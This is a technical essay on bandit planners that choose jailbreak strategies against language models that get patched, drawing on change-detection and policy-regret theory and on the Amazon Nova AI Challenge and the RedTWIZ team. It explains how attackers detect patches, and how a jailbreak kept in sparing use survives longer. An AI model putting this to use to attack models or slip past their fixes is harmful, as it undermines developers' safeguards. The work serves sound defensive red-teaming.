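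With a long list of strategies, a red team could keep the old ranking after a patch but discard the success rates. The planner would try the strategies in their old order and judge them only on new results. This works well if the patch weakens every strategy about equally, as a filter on one subject might, because the order stays the same even though the rates change. It works badly if the patch targets the most successful attack, because the top of the ranking is then wrong.

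Huang and colleagues clear the record of every strategy after a change, and argue that clearing just some of the records is likely to help only if one knows what kind of change to expect. A developer's red team often knows what a patch does. If the release notes describe a fix for one encoding trick, the planner can reset the encoding strategies and keep the records for the rest.

### Detecting an unannounced patch

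An outside team often has to infer from a run of failures that the model has been patched. A change detector automates this by monitoring each strategy's results and resetting the planner when they no longer fit the old success rate.

Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, combined UCB with a classic detector called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each strategy, the detector averages the first $M$ results to get a baseline, $\hat u_0$. After that it keeps a running total of how far the results fall short of the baseline:

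$$g_k=\max\bigl(0,\; g_{k-1}+\hat u_0-y_k-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that makes the total drift back towards zero while nothing has changed. A second total, with the signs of $\hat u_0$ and $y_k$ swapped, tracks rises. The detector reports a change when either total reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose a strategy has a baseline of 40 percent and the margin is 0.1. Each failure adds 0.3 to the total and each success subtracts 0.7. Before the patch, the total tends to fall by 0.1 per attempt. If a patch cuts the success rate to 10 percent, it rises by 0.2 per attempt on average. Liu and colleagues tuned $h$ around $\ln(T/Y)$, which is 6.2 for 2,000 attempts and four change points. Their formula for the expected delay then gives at most

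$$\frac{h+1}{|u_1-\hat u_0|-\varepsilon}=\frac{7.2}{0.3-0.1}=36$$

attempts with that strategy, where $u_1$ is the new success rate.

A lower threshold would detect the patch sooner but cause more false alarms. Even at 6.2, the bound allows up to 26 false alarms in 2,000 attempts, though the true number may be much lower. The baseline is also hard to measure accurately, because it takes about 90 results to measure a 40 percent success rate to within 10 points, and seven strategies cannot all get that many in the 400 attempts between patches.

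A fall from 10 to 5 percent is far harder to detect. The margin has to shrink to about 0.017, and the threshold has to rise to about 15 to keep the same bound on false alarms. The expected delay is then up to about 480 attempts with that one strategy, and estimating the baseline accurately would take more than 1,000 results. But a tester who misses such a fall loses at most five successes per 100 attempts.

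CUSUM needs the size of the smallest change in advance. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, avoided this with GLR-klUCB. Its bandit part is klUCB, a version of UCB with tighter confidence bounds for yes-or-no rewards. Its detector, the generalised likelihood ratio test, considers every way of splitting a strategy's $n$ results into an earlier and a later part, and measures how much better two success rates fit than one. It reports a change when

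$$\max_s\bigl[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{\text{early}},\hat\mu)+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{\text{late}},\hat\mu)\bigr]\ge\ln\frac{n^{3/2}}{\delta}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of results in the earlier part and $\hat\mu$ is the average of all the results. The function $\mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ measures how poorly a rate of $y$ fits results that average $x$, and $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm.

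With $\delta=1/\sqrt{T}$ and 300 earlier results, a fall from 40 to 10 percent takes about 66 attempts to detect. For a fall from 10 to 5 percent with the same 300 earlier results, the left side would level off at about 6.2 on average, no matter how many attempts followed, while the threshold is above 12. Detecting this smaller fall would take roughly 1,800 results before the patch and as many after it.

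The third and simplest detector, used in M-UCB, compares the number of successes in the two halves of a strategy's last $w$ results (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2018, *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*). The paper's formula for choosing $w$ gives about 2,240 results for a 30-point change, so at the recommended setting the detector could not start within the example run.

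| Planner | Must know in advance | Resets | Fall from 40% to 10% | Fall from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM-UCB | Smallest change, number of changes | One strategy | 36 attempts | 480 attempts |
| M-UCB | Smallest change, number of changes | All strategies | Not within 2,000 | Not within 2,000 |
| GLR-klUCB | Length of the run | One or all | 66 attempts | Not within 2,000 |

Resetting one strategy suits a narrow fix because the other strategies' records are still valid. After a broad retraining, resetting all strategies means the planner doesn't have to detect the same patch seven times. Besson and colleagues proved slightly stronger results for resetting all strategies, but both versions of GLR-klUCB did well in their simulations.

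None of these detectors can identify why a success rate changed. A stricter judge or a new batch with more biology requests could trigger a reset just as a patch would. A red team should therefore keep the mix of requests steady while it watches for patches.

### Falls are easier to detect than rises

A detector soon has enough results to detect a fall in the success rate of the strategy the planner uses most, but it gets none from a strategy the planner has stopped trying. Detection-based planners therefore force some exploration. CUSUM-UCB chooses a strategy at random for a fixed share of its attempts. Liu and colleagues tuned this share around $\sqrt{Y/T}\,\ln(T/Y)$, which is 28 percent in the example, so each of the seven strategies gets a forced attempt about once every 25 attempts. If an update raises the success rate of historical framing from 10 to 70 percent, CUSUM needs about 14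 results to detect the rise. Forced exploration alone would take about 360 attempts to collect them, almost the whole interval between patches. The random attempts would also reduce the number of successes over the run by about 215.

GLR-klUCB forces far fewer attempts. At the setting Besson and colleagues suggest, it initially forces an attempt with each strategy about once every 430 attempts, so in a short run the planner depends almost entirely on klUCB's ordinary exploration. When Huang and colleagues removed forced exploration in runs of 10 million attempts, average regret rose from 20,729 to 22,260. They take this as evidence that forced exploration helps, but with only 20 runs per version and a wide spread between runs, the difference could easily be chance.

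Gerogiannis and colleagues tested GLR-klUCB in simulations with ten changes in 100,000 attempts. It declared an average of 8.3 changes when each real change affected a random set of strategies, but only 1.2 when each made the worst strategy the best. The changes in the second test were also much smaller, so they would have been harder to detect even in a strategy that the planner used often.

### Does detection beat forgetting?

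Detection usually beat forgetting in the experiments that compared them. Liu and colleagues used click rates for Yahoo news articles. With five articles, CUSUM-UCB's regret grew roughly as $T^{0.69}$, while the regret of sliding-window and discounted UCB grew linearly. With 100 articles, which is closer to a red team with 70 strategies, the exponent for CUSUM-UCB was 0.85, and the other two methods' regret still grew linearly. Cao and colleagues report that M-UCB had at most half the regret of the best competing method in both of their experiments, even though the data did not meet the conditions of their proof.

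Huang and colleagues ran the simulation that most closely resembles frequent patching. They compared five strategies over 100,000 attempts, with changes of 10 to 40 points arriving at random intervals. The table gives average regret for two rates of change.

| Planner | Change every 316 attempts on average | Change every 10,200 attempts on average |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, no detection | 13,877 | 7,563 |
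| CUSUM with klUCB | 14,294 | 4,455 |
| M-UCB's detector with klUCB | 12,343 | 3,513 |
| Likelihood ratio test with klUCB | 6,191 | 972 |

The likelihood ratio test cut regret by more than half even when changes came every 316 attempts, although it often missed several changes in a row. CUSUM did slightly worse than no detection at that pace. Besson and colleagues also found mistakes in the proof of CUSUM-UCB's regret bound, which is another reason to prefer the likelihood ratio test. Huang and colleagues didn't include sliding-window UCB. Also, a planner with 100,000 attempts has far more chances to recover from a missed change than one with 2,000.

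### Planning without a patch count

Several planners have near-optimal regret bounds without knowing how many changes will come. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced the first, AdSwitch. It discards strategies that have proved worse than the best, but sometimes tests them again and restarts completely if it detects a change. For each test, it randomly picks a size of change to look for and makes enough attempts in a row to detect it. Detecting a 5-point change takes 36 times as many attempts as detecting a 30-point change. AdSwitch decides how often to test based on the number of changes it has found so far.

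AdSwitch's computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of attempts, so Besson and colleagues had to simplify it for their simulations. GLR-klUCB greatly outperformed the simplified version.

MASTER, from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, runs copies of a bandit algorithm for different lengths of time and always follows the copy with the shortest scheduled run. Short copies are meant to detect large changes, and long ones small changes. MASTER uses two tests, one for rewards above earlier optimistic estimates and one for rewards below them.

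Gerogiannis and colleagues argue that these tests cannot detect anything in runs of practical length. For 2,000 attempts, the more sensitive test requires an average gap of at least 36 between the estimates and the rewards, but the gap cannot exceed 1 because both lie between 0 and 1. In Huang and colleagues' simulation with a change every 316 attempts, MASTER had a regret of 14,764, which was higher than that of UCB without any detection.

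*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) defines which changes justify a restart. It calls a strategy unsafe once its total shortfall against the best strategy over some stretch of $n$ attempts reaches about $\sqrt{Kn}$, where $K$ is the number of strategies. A restart is justified only when no safe strategy is left, which the paper calls a significant shift.

With seven strategies, a favourite that falls 30 points behind the best becomes unsafe after 78 attempts. One that falls 5 points behind would take 2,800 attempts, so that patch does not count in a run of 2,000. A patch that cuts role play's success rate from 60 to 45 percent while translation stays at 40 does not count either, because role play is still the best choice. GLR-klUCB might detect that fall and restart unnecessarily. The retraining of Gemini would not have needed a restart either, because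 tree search remained the best method.

Suk and Kpotufe's planner, META, eliminates strategies that have become unsafe and replays them at random times to check whether they have improved. It restarts when it has eliminated every strategy. Its regret bound depends on the number of significant shifts, which META does not need as an input. The bound also includes a factor of $\log^3 T$, which is about 440 for 2,000 attempts, so it is useless for a small red team. The definition of a significant shift is still useful, because it implies that a red team needs to worry about a patch only if its favourite strategy is no longer close to the best.

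Recent work has mostly refined ways of combining a detector with a standard bandit algorithm. Huang and colleagues proved that any detector and any bandit algorithm that meet certain conditions achieve near-optimal regret when combined, provided the changes are far enough apart. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) extends this approach to strategies whose state keeps changing even when the planner is not using them. Its method forces exploration less and less often until the next reset, and the setting that controls this exploration does not depend on the number of changes.

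### Choosing by what the red team knows

A red team that knows the release dates doesn't need a detector. It should restart at each release, keep a weak prior for strategies that were working, and try the others a few more times. If it also knows what the patch changed, it can limit the restart to the strategies affected.

If the team knows roughly how often patches come but not when, the choice depends on the number of attempts between patches. With several hundred or more, GLR-klUCB is the best-supported option, mainly for detecting large drops in the favourite attack's success rate. With fewer than about 100, the planner would spend most of each interval waiting for the detector to register the patch, so discounted or sliding-window Thompson sampling makes more sense. GLR-klUCB is also a good default for a team that knows nothing about the schedule, since it doesn't require the number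 of patches or their size.

An outside team can often detect a patch sooner by replaying saved attacks than by watching a strategy's average success rate. If each saved attack works 95 percent of the time and failures are independent, the chance that three different ones all fail is about 1 in 8,000. Replaying three every day or two would therefore reveal a patch that blocks them, and the planner could restart as if the developer had announced it. This method would miss a patch that leaves the saved attacks working. It also cannot find new weaknesses, so the planner still has to retry old failures occasionally.

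## Do the guarantees hold when successful attacks cause the patches?

The guarantees hold, but they no longer mean much. A regret bound compares the planner with the best choices against the target as it was actually patched, but different choices would have caused different patches. No planner can guarantee a good result under a comparison that accounts for this, unless the target's reactions are limited, for example because they wear off or affect only the strategy that caused them. This may not matter to a developer's own red team, since its job is to cause patches.

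### Changes that do and don't depend on the planner

Some changes to a target would happen whatever the planner did. For example, a developer might release a new model on a planned date, or loosen a filter because it blocks too many harmless requests. Other changes happen because an attack succeeded, as when OpenAI retrained the model behind its Atlas browser.

Bandit theorists call a strategy restless if its success rate changes with time, and rested if the rate changes only when the planner uses it. The guarantees for sliding-window and discounted UCB apply to restless strategies. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* indexes each reward by the attempt number, not by how often the planner has used the strategy. In this model, role play has the same success rate at attempt 500 whether the planner has used it 400 times or never.

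Dynamic regret compares an algorithm with the sum of the best success rates available at each attempt. That sum shows what a better planner would have achieved only if the planner would have faced the same success rates. When successful attacks cause patches, the sum describes an impossible attacker, who always uses the best strategy while the developer responds to someone else's attacks.

The first step of the proof also assumes that the number of change points, $Y$, doesn't depend on the planner. It multiplies $Y$ by the number of bad choices allowed after each change point. Suppose instead that a developer ships a patch after every ten successes. A planner that succeeds in 40 percent of 2,000 attempts then causes 80 patches. With a window of 123, this part of the bound is $80 \times 123 = 9{,}840$ bad choices. A planner that found fewer jailbreaks would have a better bound because it would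 cause fewer patches.

Patches triggered by successes also bias the results from unpatched periods, though this problem is easier to fix. If a strategy works 80 percent of the time and a patch follows its tenth success, the runs still unpatched after 12 attempts are the unlucky ones, with an average observed success rate of 69 percent. The proof for RAW-UCB, the planner for falling success rates, avoids this problem because Seznec and colleagues assume only that the random error in each result averages zero given everything that came before. But that assumption doesn't change what the planner is compared with.

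### A filter after ten successes

Suppose the planner has 1,000 attempts. Strategy A succeeds 80 percent of the time, but after its tenth success the developer adds a broad filter that cuts every strategy's success rate to 5 percent. Strategy B succeeds 40 percent of the time and never causes a patch.

With A, the first ten successes take 12.5 attempts on average, and the other 987.5 attempts yield about 49 more, for a total of about 59. Using only B yields 400 successes. Yet the planner that uses only A has zero dynamic regret, because A is the best strategy until the filter arrives and all strategies are equally bad afterwards.

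| Course of action | Successes | Dynamic regret | Successes lost compared with using only B | Best success rate still available at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 59 | 0 | 341 | 5% |
| B, but A in every 20th attempt | 143 | 95 | 257 | 5% |
| Only B | 400 | 400 | 0 | 80% |
| A until its ninth success, then B | 405 | 396 | −5 | 80% |

Dynamic regret ranks the first and third rows in the wrong order if the aim is to collect successes. Using only B has the highest regret in the table because A would have worked better at every attempt.

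Standard planners would get results close to those in the first row. By a rough calculation, UCB1 would try B about five times before the filter arrives, then finish with about 61 successes and a dynamic regret of 2. Even a planner that strongly prefers B does badly if it keeps exploring. In the second row, occasional use of A triggers the filter after about 250 attempts.

The example is artificial, but developers sometimes respond to a strong attack with a broad fix, as Anthropic did when government testers built a universal jailbreak against its classifiers.

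### Do adversarial guarantees cover this case?

Researchers often say that algorithms such as EXP3, which assume nothing about where rewards come from, also work when an opponent chooses the rewards in response to the planner. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) quotes one of the theorems that support this, for a variant called EXP3.P. With probability $1-\delta$, the regret of EXP3.P over $T$ attempts with $K$ strategies is of order $\sqrt{TK\log(K/\delta)}$, even if the rewards depend on the planner's earlier choices.

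But this regret, too, compares the planner with the best single strategy on the rewards as they occurred. In the example, suppose EXP3 divides its first attempts evenly between A and B, so that the filter arrives after about 25 attempts. With the filter arriving at that point, using only A would have brought about 69 successes over the whole run. EXP3's guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 99 from that total, so it would hold even if EXP3 failed on every attempt. Using only B would have brought 400 successes.

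When successful attacks cause the patches, the bandit algorithm faces an opponent who adapts to its choices. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) warns that against such an opponent, "the interpretation of regret is ambiguous". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and says that the usual regret has no natural interpretation in this case.

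Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that a planner could get low regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose the opponent responds to a certain action by making every action fail in the next round. A planner that repeats this action forever has almost no regret, since no other action would have worked either, but it has learned nothing about how to succeed.

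### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret as a better measure. It compares the planner with another course of action, including the reactions which that course would have caused. In terms of successes, and with a single strategy as the alternative, it is

$$R_{\text{pol}}(T)=\max_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(i,\dots,i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

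Here $\mu_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ is the success rate of attempt $t$ when the planner has made that sequence of choices. The first term covers the case where the planner uses strategy $i$ from the start and the target gets whatever patches would have followed. If the target never reacts to the planner, policy regret equals ordinary regret against the best single strategy. In the example, the planner that uses only A has a policy regret of 341, shown in the table's fourth column.

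Arora and colleagues then proved that no planner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every possible target. To defeat a given planner, they construct a target whose later responses depend only on the planner's first attempt. Every later attempt fails if the planner starts with the strategy it was most likely to try first, and succeeds otherwise.

With seven strategies, the planner's most likely first choice has a probability of at least one in seven. Over 2,000 attempts, its expected loss is therefore at least 286 successes compared with using some other strategy throughout, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A planner that always tries its strategies in the same order, as UCB1 usually does, loses all the successes it could have had. Ordinary regret is zero in all these cases, because from the second attempt onwards every strategy does equally well.

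Better learning can't help here, because the planner can detect its mistake only after it becomes irreversible. No real developer would build this target, but a permanent ban has a similar effect on an attacker who triggers it early.

Arora and colleagues also describe a target designed to defeat EXP3. It calculates the probability that EXP3 currently gives each strategy and makes that strategy fail at the same rate. EXP3 moves away from whatever it has been using most, so it ends up choosing uniformly. With seven strategies, about one attempt in seven then fails for the rest of the run. An attacker that stayed with one strategy would fail less and less often, because the target would be blocking the strategies that EXP3 would have chosen instead.

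### Targets that react only to recent attempts

A guarantee is possible if the target has bounded memory, meaning its behaviour depends only on the current attempt and the $m$ attempts before it. The planner divides the run into batches of $\tau$ attempts, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, and uses one strategy throughout each batch. At the end of a batch, it gives the average result to an ordinary bandit algorithm as the result of a single attempt.

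This works because only the first $m$ attempts of a batch can suffer from what the planner did in earlier batches. After that, the target behaves exactly as if the planner had used the current strategy all along. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

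Longer batches reduce the second term, which covers the contaminated attempts, but leave fewer rounds for learning. For EXP3, the best compromise gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for its ordinary regret. The main term is

$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With seven strategies and 2,000 attempts, this bound is about $725(m+1)$, which exceeds the number of attempts once the target's memory, $m$, reaches two attempts. If the batch length is chosen to suit a memory of 100 attempts, the bound falls below the number of attempts at about 65,000 attempts, with batches of about 300. Arora and colleagues did not prove a matching lower bound, so better methods may exist.

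A new filter or a retrained model normally stays in place, so most patches don't fit this setting. It better suits temporary measures, such as a safeguard that gets stricter for an account with many recent flags and then relaxes. Suppose the filter in the example is active only when A has succeeded at least ten times in the last 100 attempts. Over a long batch, A's success rate would settle between about 10 and 15 percent, while B's would be close to 40. A planner that learns from batches would therefore choose B, whereas one that learns from single attempts would see A succeed 80 percent of the time whenever the filter was off.

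The guarantees so far compare the planner with a single strategy. Arora and colleagues extended the result to alternatives that switch strategy a fixed number of times, using EXP3.S in place of EXP3. In the example with 2,000 attempts, the main term for four switches is about 3,900 even with a memory of one attempt. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) also starts from bounded memory and looks for restrictions on the target that make the strongest version of policy regret manageable.

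### When a strategy weakens only as the planner uses it

Some permanent patches also allow good guarantees. Suppose every successful role-play attack leads to a fix that weakens only role play, and translation keeps its success rate until the planner starts using it. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) named this kind of problem. Its motivating examples were advertisements that lose their effect as people see them again and workers who get bored with a task.

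In this case, the planner should use whichever strategy currently works best. Each strategy's success rate can only fall or stay the same as it is used. Suppose role play's rates over its first three uses are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and translation's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Always choosing the strategy with the higher current rate gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in four attempts. These are the four highest rates across both strategies, so no other order can do better.

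Levine and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. If a plan skips the best available strategy at some point, they insert that strategy there, move the later choices one step later and drop the last attempt. The new plan gains the best success rate available at that point and loses the rate of the final attempt, which can't be higher because rates never rise. Repeating the change turns any plan into the greedy one without reducing the total. The argument still works if a strategy's success rate falls with its successes rather than its attempts.

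The planner therefore has no reason to save a strong strategy for later, and using it does not weaken the others. If the filter in the example weakened only A, the planner could use A until the filter arrived, then switch to B and finish with about 405 successes, slightly more than from using B alone.

The planner still has to work out which strategy is currently best. Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016), in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, assumed that each attempt reveals a strategy's exact reward. They proved that if a planner always picks the strategy with the highest latest reward, its policy regret is at most the number of strategies, however long the run. This result doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because each attempt reveals only success or failure, which is much less informative than an exact rate.

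Levine and colleagues allowed for random results. Their planner averages each strategy's last $M$ results, however old, and picks the strategy with the highest average. Its policy regret is at most of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) improved this to about $\sqrt{KT}$, which is also the best worst-case rate when success rates never change. Its planner, FEWA, compares strategies on their latest result, then on their latest two, and so on, discarding any that fall clearly behind. For seven strategies, FEWA's full bound becomes informative at about 2,600 attempts.

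Sliding-window and discounted UCB, which both forget old results, do poorly on these problems. Levine and colleagues ran a simulation of 30,000 attempts with two options. One had an average reward of 0.5 throughout, while the other's average fell from 1 to 0.4 after 7,500 uses. Their own method had lower regret than UCB1 and both forgetting rules in all 100 runs, even though they had tuned the forgetting rules for the problem. In a test with ten options, Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues found no good setting for either rule. With a short memory, the rules kept retrying bad options that could not have changed since the last attempt, and with a long memory, they reacted too slowly to sudden drops.

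A red team therefore needs to know what causes the patches before it decides how much old data to forget. If a strategy's effectiveness changes only when the planner uses it, old failures remain valid, and retesting wastes attempts. If developers patch on their own schedule, old results go out of date even for strategies the planner has not used since.

### Patches that spread

The argument for the greedy choice fails when using one strategy weakens another. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) models this with a network in which using a strategy also changes every strategy linked to it.

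Suppose the strategies form separate families, and each use of a strategy weakens its whole family but nothing outside it. A planner can then treat each family as a single option with the current success rate of its best member, so always choosing the option with the highest rate is still optimal. Genalti and colleagues show that RAW-UCB has strong guarantees in this setting even when the families aren't specified in advance. This may be a fair description of patches that each cover a whole class of attacks, such as all encoding tricks.

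Overlapping families are much harder. Suppose role play and translation each work half the time, and a combination of the two works 60 percent of the time. Fixing either one also weakens the combination, and fixing the combination weakens both. For simplicity, assume a strategy stops working once it and the strategies linked to it have been used 100 times in total. With 200 attempts, a greedy planner uses the combination 100 times and gets 60 successes, after which nothing works. Using role play 100 times and then translation 100 times gets 100 successes.

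For networks in general, Genalti and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard even when every success rate is known in advance, so no efficient method is known. They also proved that no planner can learn to do well on these problems in general. The links in their networks work in both directions, so even this model doesn't cover the filter in the two-strategy example, where using A ruins B but using B doesn't affect A.

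Mixing the two causes of change also breaks the guarantees, even when no patch spreads. Seznec and colleagues show this in the paper that introduced RAW-UCB, using an example with two strategies and no randomness. In red-teaming terms, role play succeeds every time for its first 1,000 uses and then stops working. Translation earns half a success per attempt but stops working after 1,000 total attempts with either strategy, perhaps because of a scheduled release. Over 2,000 attempts, a greedy planner uses role play until it stops working and ends with 1,000 successes, because translation has stopped working by then too. Using translation for the first 1,000 attempts and role play for the rest would earn 1,500.

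A planner can't simply adopt this second plan, because role play might never wear out, and then every early attempt with translation loses half a success. The two cases look identical for the first 1,000 attempts. Seznec and colleagues show that in one of them, any planner must lose a number of successes equal to at least an eighth of all attempts, which is 250 here. Real targets probably change in both ways, since developers patch what red teams report and also release new models on a schedule.

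Reopened weaknesses cause a different problem. The exchange argument drops the final attempt because its success rate can't be higher than the best rate available earlier. If an update can restore an old attack, the final attempt may be the most valuable one. The same is true if strategies improve with use. Heidari and colleagues compare an option that always gives a reward of 0.1 with one that gives $1/T$ on its first use, $2/T$ on its second and so on. Over 1,000 attempts, a planner that stays with the first option gets a total of 100 and has no ordinary regret, because the unused second option never offers a higher immediate reward. Using the second option throughout would have given a total of about 500. Heidari and colleagues leave open what to do when an option improves at first and then decays, as an attack might if the attacker model refines it until the developer patches it.

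### Should a red team hold back?

Low policy regret is the wrong goal for a developer's own red team, at least if the reward is the number of successful attacks. In the two-strategy example, a planner collects the most successes by stopping its use of A just before the tenth success, so that the developer never adds the filter. The weakness then stays in place, and A still works 80 percent of the time. A planner that uses only A gets 341 fewer successes than one that uses only B, because the patch prevents those attacks, but the developer ends up with a target on which nothing works more than 5 percent of the time.

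The greedy choice is bad for collecting successes but good for the developer here, because it finds the most serious weakness fast. This is also a reason not to train or tune a planner on total successes across several patches. An ordinary bandit algorithm doesn't plan ahead, so it won't avoid A to get more successes later, but a batched planner could learn to do so if the target had temporary safeguards. The red team would then see a steady success rate of 40 percent and might never learn how well A works.

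Policy regret matters more to people who benefit when a weakness stays unpatched. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to use it sparingly. A team in a tournament such as Amazon's, where defenders can improve their systems between rounds, may also want to save its best attack. A red team that wants to estimate what a patient attacker could achieve should measure policy regret too, as long as it reports every weakness it finds to the developer afterwards.

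For ordinary testing, the developer can avoid most of the problem by running the planner against a fixed copy of the target and applying patches between runs. Within each run, the success rates then don't depend on the planner's choices, so the guarantees for a fixed target apply. But the planner in the example would use A for nearly the whole run and report about 800 successes, although the developer needed only ten to build the filter. The red team should therefore retire a strategy once it has supplied enough examples for a fix. A few examples may be enough, since Peng and colleagues needed only one of each attack to train their classifier.

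## What has happened when planners met a changed target?

Planners have usually beaten a fixed order of attacks when they could explore the changed target first, but they can't help when the whole set of attacks has stopped working. The main evidence comes from a contest in which the defenders retrained between tournaments and from an experiment that added filters to GPT-5.2. In both, the target stayed the same while the planner was learning, so the forgetting rules have not been tested directly on a language model patched mid-run.

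### A contest with retrained defenders

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's first year. Five university teams built automated attackers, and five built AI coding assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter Amazon model. The defending teams could retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt and add small filters.

In each of three tournaments, every attacker had 200 scored conversations of up to five prompts with every defender. An attack succeeded if the defender wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a malicious request. An automated tool checked the code, and three human experts judged the responses to malicious requests. The organisers multiplied each attacker's success rate by a diversity score so that a team could not win by repeating one attack. Most diversity scores were above 90 percent, so they made little difference.

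Defenders lost points for becoming less useful. In the first tournament, one defender stopped 87 percent of attacks but finished fourth of five because its usefulness had dropped to 75 percent of the original model's. The penalty limited how far a team could patch its assistant by making it refuse more.

After the first tournament, attacking teams complained that 200 conversations were too few to tailor their attacks to each defender. The organisers then added 200 unscored probing conversations per pairing. Teams could not adjust their systems by hand between probing and scoring, but their software could adapt automatically. This suits a bandit planner, which can explore during probing without losing points.

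Defending teams trained their models on conversations from earlier tournaments. The organisers also shuffled the defenders' labels for each tournament, so attackers couldn't match old results to a particular opponent. A planner had to learn about each defender from scratch, as it would if it were restarted at a known release.

The table adds up the successful attacks in each tournament's 5,000 scored conversations, leaving out technical failures.

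| Tournament | Vulnerable code | Help with malicious requests | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 967 | 587 | 31% |
| 2 | 1,378 | 237 | 32% |
| 3 | 1,039 | 178 | 24% |

Defenders got much better at refusing malicious requests, while attackers turned to vulnerable code. Some of the fall in the third column may come from how conversations were counted, because the experts judged only those in which the tool had found no vulnerable code. Sahai and colleagues conclude that defenders became safer with each tournament. But the overall success rate stayed almost level between the first two tournaments, probably because attackers also improved.

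The attackers' rankings also changed a lot from one tournament to the next. Sahai and colleagues believe this happened because defenders were more likely to train on the attacks of successful teams. This is plausible, but the published leaderboards are anonymised, so outsiders cannot check it for every team, though one team, RedTWIZ, published its own scores. Sahai and colleagues suggest holding tournaments more often, or running the contest continuously, and averaging the results. Teams would then have less reason to hold back their best attacks, which policy regret can reward them for doing.

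### RedTWIZ in rehearsal

In practice runs, Horal and colleagues, who built RedTWIZ, tested four planners on three general-purpose models. Each planner chose 200 attacks after a probing stage of 200. The baseline was round robin, which uses the strategies in turn and learns nothing.

| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
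| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

On Llama, the seven strategies succeeded between 55 and 93 percent of the time under round robin, so a bad choice made little difference. With 200 attacks per planner, each success rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The one-point differences between the learning planners are therefore within sampling error, and even their lead over round robin could be chance.

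Claude resisted most attacks, so choosing well mattered far more. All three learning planners nearly doubled the baseline's success rate or did better. Thompson sampling finished 13.5 points ahead of epsilon-greedy, a larger gap than chance in the scored attacks alone would likely produce. But each planner had only one run, and luck during probing could have led it to a better or worse strategy.

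The Llama results show how much two runs can differ. Code translation, which asks the target to convert code from one programming language to another, succeeded in 27 of 29 attempts under round robin. Thompson sampling used it only twice in its scored stage and gave 121 of the 200 attempts to code completion, which succeeded 86 percent of the time.

Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the tournaments, although Thompson sampling had done better on Claude. UCB spread its attempts more evenly, and the researchers worried that the other planners would concentrate on a few short-lived weaknesses.

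### RedTWIZ in the tournaments

| Tournament | RedTWIZ's system | RedTWIZ's score | Rank among five attackers | Top attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four strategies, no planner | 27.83% | 4th | 42.32% |
| 2 | Seven strategies, UCB | 34.93% | 2nd | 36.43% |
| 3 | Refined strategies, UCB, second planner for type of harm | 12.29% | 5th | 55.86% |

UCB may have contributed to the improvement in the second tournament, but RedTWIZ also had three more strategies and could probe its opponents for the first time. The defenders and the rival attackers had changed too. Nobody ran the new strategies without the planner against the same defenders, so the planner's contribution is unknown.

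The collapse in the third tournament also does not show that the planner failed, because a planner can only choose among the strategies its team has built. Horal and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to more resilient defenders. However, the leading attacker had attacks that still worked, and succeeded in more than half of its conversations with those defenders. Against one defender, RedTWIZ had no successes in 200 conversations, while the leader had 131.

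RedTWIZ also fell further than most other attackers. The four attackers below the leader averaged 30 percent in the second tournament and 17 percent in the third. The larger drop fits the organisers' explanation, since a team that had just come second would have supplied many successful attacks for defenders to train on. But this evidence is weak, because it comes from one team in one tournament and RedTWIZ had also changed its own attacks.

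The planner's choices are easier to see in the second tournament, because Horal and colleagues report how often it used each strategy against each defender. The table compares the strategy the planner used most with the one that had the highest success rate under the official scoring.

| Defender | Most-used strategy | Most successful strategy | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered harmless coding requests: 111 attempts, 25% | Code translation: 69 attempts, 43.5% | 30% |
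| 2 | Code translation: 74 attempts, 16% | Code completion: 42 attempts, 29% | 23.5% |
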